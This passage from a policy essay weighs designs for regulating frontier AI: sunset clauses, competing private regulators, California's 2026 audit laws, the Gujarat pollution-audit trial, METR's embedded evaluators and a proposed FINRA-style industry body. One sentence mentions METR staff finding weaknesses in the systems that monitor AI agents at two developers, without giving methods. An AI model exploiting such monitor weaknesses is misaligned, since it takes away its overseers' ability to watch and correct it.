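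Very strict rules can also lead to deaths by delaying technology that would save lives. In the LessWrong discussion, Matthew Barnett, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at not much more than 10 percent, considered a one-year pause in AI development. About 0.7 percent of people die each year, so if advanced AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would mean that 0.7 percent of the population died who could have been saved. Counting only people alive now, a pause would have to lower the chance of human extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Barnett thought a pause might do that but doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would. Kokotajlo expected a pause at the right moment to improve the odds by at least ten points. The assumption that AI would prevent every death is very optimistic, so the true threshold is probably lower. But the two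 disagree about how much a pause would reduce the risk, and a larger estimate of the danger would not resolve that.

The case for any rule therefore depends heavily on how much of its intended benefit it delivers in practice. In the original example, reducing the share lost to capture from 70 percent to 50 percent raises the best net gain from 3.3 to 18. Legislators may achieve more by protecting a rule against capture than by arguing about how strict to make it.

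## Rules designed to resist capture and entrenchment

Legislators can protect a rule against capture and entrenchment in several ways, but a protection against one can make the other worse. A sunset clause is the clearest example. A federal AI law would normally survive as long as 41 senators were willing to block its repeal, but if it had a sunset clause, 41 senators could end it by blocking its renewal. The clause would make an outdated rule much easier to remove, but companies that wanted no rule would only have to block the renewal vote.

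### What the states learned from sunset laws

In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which set expiry dates for the state's regulatory agencies, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Supporters hoped the laws would make agencies prove their worth regularly. In its first round, Colorado spent more than $200,000 reviewing 13 agencies and abolished three minor ones, whose combined spending had been less than $10,000 a year. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their sunset laws, largely because the reviews took a lot of work and led to very few closures.

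Texas has kept one of the most thorough systems for reviewing state agencies. A commission of legislators and members of the public, with a permanent staff, reviews each agency about every 12 years and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it. By the commission's count, the state has abolished about 40 agencies since the late 1970s and merged or moved about 50 more. Legislators renew most agencies, usually with changes. Those changes may matter more than the closures, because a staff report and a deadline make legislators reopen statutes they would otherwise leave alone.

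When a rule comes up for renewal, the process also attracts the people with the most at stake. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, although many states had put their licensing boards through sunset reviews. As Olson would have predicted, members of a licensed trade come to defend the licence that keeps out rivals, while the customers who pay for it don't attend.

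The Texas agency that regulates oil and gas, still called the Railroad Commission, went through three reviews between 2010 and 2017. Its elected commissioners accept campaign donations from the industry. Reviewers recommended limiting those donations and renaming the agency so that voters would know what it does. Legislators did neither, and in 2017 they renewed the agency for another 12 years.

Politicians can also use the deadline to bargain over something else. In 2017 a bill to keep open the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, failed after the lieutenant governor held it back to force a special session on other subjects, including which toilets transgender people could use. Legislators renewed the board in the special session.

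States sometimes let a rule lapse and later bring it back. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home there, and the legislature restored licensing the following year. Licensing might not have stopped the owners, since licensed funeral homes elsewhere have also mistreated bodies.

For frontier AI, lobbying over renewal is the greater worry. If a testing rule cost developers $200 million a year, a five-year sunset clause would put $1 billion at stake at each renewal, and developers would know the date years in advance. The rule's supporters would have to raise money and attract public interest by the same date, even if no recent disaster had kept AI in the news. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting only the coverage threshold expire and stating what replaces it if nobody acts, such as a threshold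 chosen by an agency. Companies would then gain less from blocking a vote.

A mandatory review avoids the deadline, because the rule stays in force while someone evaluates it. But legislators can ignore the findings. Congress found a way to force a decision when it closed surplus military bases between 1988 and 2005. Independent commissions drew up lists of bases to close, and each list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it. Members could not trade votes to save particular bases, and five rounds closed more than 350 installations. A commission could propose a package of changes to an AI law under the same rule, though companies would then try to influence who sat on it.

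### Regulatory markets

Another approach is to let private bodies write the detailed rules and compete with one another. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed requirements for AI, but that industry bodies shouldn't decide questions of value, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Their scheme has five steps.

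1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. It might, for example, require a bank to let software sample its transactions automatically.
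5. The government audits the private regulators and makes rules for competition between them.

The scheme mainly addresses rule entrenchment. A private regulator can replace an outdated test without waiting for a statute, and if it doesn't, a rival with a better test may win its clients. Hadfield and Clark also expect competition to produce new technology for checking AI systems, which they think governments are unlikely to build.

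Companies may choose the laxest regulator. Credit rating agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay, are a discouraging precedent. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found that the ratings of the two older agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, became more generous and predicted default less well as Fitch took business from them. A 2013 study by Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues found that New York garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car on its emissions test.

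Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would check whether each regulator achieves the required outcome. This could work for fraud, which happens often enough to count, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the clients of a lax regulator have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and the clients of a strict one have a 0.1 percent chance. The chance of five years without a disaster is 95 percent under the lax regulator and 99.5 percent under the strict one, so a clean record is almost no evidence that a regulator is strict. The government would have to judge the regulators' tests directly, which requires the technical skill it was assumed to lack. Hadfield and Clark themselves do not think regulatory markets will work in all circumstances.

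### Ball's opt-in scheme

Dean Ball's plan also relies on competing private bodies, but developers could decline to join.

1. A legislature authorises the government to license private governance bodies, as many as it sees fit.
2. A developer may join one or remain under ordinary law.
3. The private body checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care.
4. In return, the developer gains protection from tort suits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. Civil rights and consumer protection laws still apply.

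According to Ball, the private bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. In a newsletter summary, he added that the government would relicense them periodically and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers.

A voluntary scheme lets developers leave a regulator that is too strict, but it doesn't by itself protect the public from one that is too lax. Suppose a developer expects to pay $30 million a year in claims over misuse. A strict private body would require $20 million of precautions that halve the misuse, while a lax one would charge $2 million and leave the misuse unchanged. If both offer full protection from the claims, the developer saves $10 million by joining the strict body and $28 million by joining the lax one. Under the lax body, victims suffer as much as before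 but can't recover anything from the developer, which also loses a reason to prevent the harm.

The public would then be worse off than with no scheme, so the scheme depends on the government revoking the licences of lax bodies. A legislature could also make a private body pay part of the damages when a certified developer's model causes harm. Like an insurer, the body would then have a reason to charge careless developers more or refuse to certify them.

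### California's two laws of 2026

A weaker version of this idea became law in California when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against suits for injury and property damage, but the final law does not include it.

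The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A lax audit therefore can't take away a victim's right to sue, which was the worst risk in Ball's plan. Developers also lose much of their reason to pay for an audit, although Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest ones from 2028.

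The law addresses rule entrenchment by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly. It protects less well against capture. The working groups that advise on standards must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge would be hard to replace, but they would be helping to define how auditors judge their employers. Each designated auditor must report to the legislature every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, so outsiders can at least look for conflicts of interest.

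A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. It bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. According to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a stricter earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

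In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because it had hired staff from the body that inspects American auditors and used leaked lists of the audits that body planned to check. A required gap between working for an inspector and working for a firm it inspects may reduce this risk. But few people can assess a frontier model, so a long gap would also shrink the supply of auditors.

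Registration could also protect large audit firms from smaller competitors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally through fees, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a global accounting firm could afford much more easily than a university laboratory.

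### The Gujarat audit trial

SB 813 lets a company choose and pay its own auditor, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. The best evidence on whether this is enough to keep audits honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants had to hire private auditors and submit their reports every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator. The economists randomly selected 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for the trial, which changed the audit system in four ways.

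- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of readings for particles in smoke exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors.

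The plants in the trial also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted the most. Honest reports could have this effect because the regulator could already punish serious polluters, including by closing them. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors randomly across the state.

The researchers made the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. It does suggest that a ban on results-based pay, such as California's, is a weak safeguard. Even under such a ban, auditors know that a disappointed client can hire someone else next year.

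### Evaluators inside AI companies

Evaluators now working inside AI companies resemble Gujarat's old auditors in some ways and the reformed ones in others. In October 2026 Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of how the models work.

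David Sacks disputed METR's independence in September, calling the organization "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

METR says it depends on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though Barnes earlier described a looser rule under which METR would accept money from some of them. It does accept free access to models and a large amount of free use. Its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

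Sacks's claim about investors has some support. METR's donor list includes recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which, according to Townhall, directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, has alleged a further link through foundations connected with Dustin Moskovitz, another investor. Protos repeats this allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but has not verified it. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. A foundation still has more to give away if its shares rise, but this is a weaker incentive than a fee from the company under review.

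In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly reported "a significant issue" in one of Anthropic's risk reports, where Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was poor evidence about the level of risk. It has also published exercises in which its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. These findings show that METR is willing to embarrass a developer, but not whether a more distant evaluator would have been harsher.

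METR's dependence on access may influence it more than its donors do. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise, including a "silent exit option" for companies, and led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Companies can also influence what evaluators hear from employees. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

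Anthropic doesn't pay METR, so METR avoids one problem that Gujarat's auditors had. But Anthropic chose METR, and as long as the arrangement is voluntary, it can choose someone else. A law could give evaluators a right of access, protect employees who talk to them, and have a public body assign evaluators to companies. If every developer paid into a common fund, the fund could pay evaluators so that they didn't depend on the company they were judging. That might satisfy both METR, which refuses companies' money, and Apollo Research, whose *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay.

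Two features of the Gujarat scheme would be hard to copy for AI. Random assignment would leave few possible matches because there are only a handful of experienced AI evaluators. Repeat checks would also be less conclusive, because engineers could repeat a smoke reading with an instrument, whereas two competent teams might reasonably disagree about how dangerous a model is. A regulator could still check an evaluator by having a second team repeat some of its tests, or by secretly weakening a safeguard in a test copy of a model to see whether the evaluator noticed.

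### A self-regulatory body for frontier AI

A single private body could set the tests and choose the evaluators for the whole AI industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

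Under Hassabis's plan, the new body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of tests. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangers such as skill at cyberattacks. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would update the tests regularly, perhaps every three months initially, and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis hoped the body would be running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

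Frequent updates would help keep rules from becoming entrenched, and a definition based on test scores would not become outdated the way a fixed computing threshold does. The obvious objection is capture, because the industry would fund the body that decided which models could reach the market, and developers would at first advise on the tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the heads of Microsoft and its AI division endorsed the plan. Their approval proves little by itself, but Stigler would have expected established firms to welcome control over entry.

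Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed a self-regulatory body in April, replies in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that every kind of regulator risks capture. He argues that the structure of a self-regulatory body can limit this risk and suggests several protections.

- **A board with an independent majority.** FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Thomas would have developers elect the industry members together, so that no company owned a seat.
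- **A supervisor that can act alone.** A federal agency would approve every rule. It could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body failed to produce a good one.
- **A threshold outside the members' control.** The supervisor would decide which developers the rules covered, because established companies would want to draw the line to suit themselves.
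- **Funding from a levy on computing.** Companies that supply computing power would pay and pass on the cost, so no developer could threaten to withhold its contribution.

The supervisor's deadline also addresses entrenchment. Thomas warns that without pressure, the body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop.

One of his protections could work against the others. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent members. He wants this so that companies respect the people who judge them, but it would also let the industry members block candidates likely to be tough on the industry.

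How well self-regulation works depends heavily on whether someone can punish members. American chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. The programme had no real penalties at first, and a 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members improved their environmental record more slowly than comparable companies outside it. American nuclear companies founded their own inspection body within months of the accident at Three Mile Island, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it a success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Each company knew that an accident at any plant could ruin them all, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could step in if the industry's inspectors failed. Frontier developers might have a similar shared interest, since a disaster caused by one of them could bring harsh laws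 for all.

FINRA has had serious failures. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received several warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion, but had not investigated them properly. But SEC staff had suspected Stanford since 1997 and also failed to stop him for more than a decade. The case is evidence against supervised self-regulation only if a government agency would have done better.

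### A new agency or an existing one

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary government agency most of the same advantages, including industry funding, expert committees and faster procedures, but he doubts that it would. He estimates that a top AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The British and American AI safety institutes have hired able staff for less, but an agency with power over every frontier model would need many more of them.

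Supporters of a new expert agency hope that having its own staff and funding would make it less dependent on the companies. As Laffont and Tirole's model implies, someone outside the agency would still have to check what it reported.

Independent funding also has risks. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its human drug programme. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency and the industry negotiate targets for how quickly it reviews drugs. In a 2008 article, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although officials disputed some of the data. An AI agency that had to finish each review in 30 days might also rush its approvals.

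Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, appointed by President Trump, ordered staff to stop most of their work and declined to request the next payment. Independent funding can protect an agency from Congress, but not from a president who doesn't want it to act. Thomas writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore expects any AI agency to follow the party in power, and thinks a private board would be more independent. This removal power also makes Callander's proposal for an early independent agency harder to carry out.

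Adding AI duties to an existing agency is quicker and cheaper than creating a new one, and an agency that oversees many industries may be harder for any one of them to capture. But the new duties can conflict with the old ones, as they did at the Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service. The Commerce Department, which contains the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traditionally promotes American industry. The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulatory body but can't test a model for biological dangers.

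Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, because it already has the core expertise. He would move its model testing out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory body, but keep it in the Commerce Department and leave general standards work with the institute. Congress could avoid much of the harm from a mistake by adding powers gradually. An existing office could start collecting incident reports immediately, and it would need far more staff, money and protection from the industry only if Congress later gave it the power to stop a model's release.
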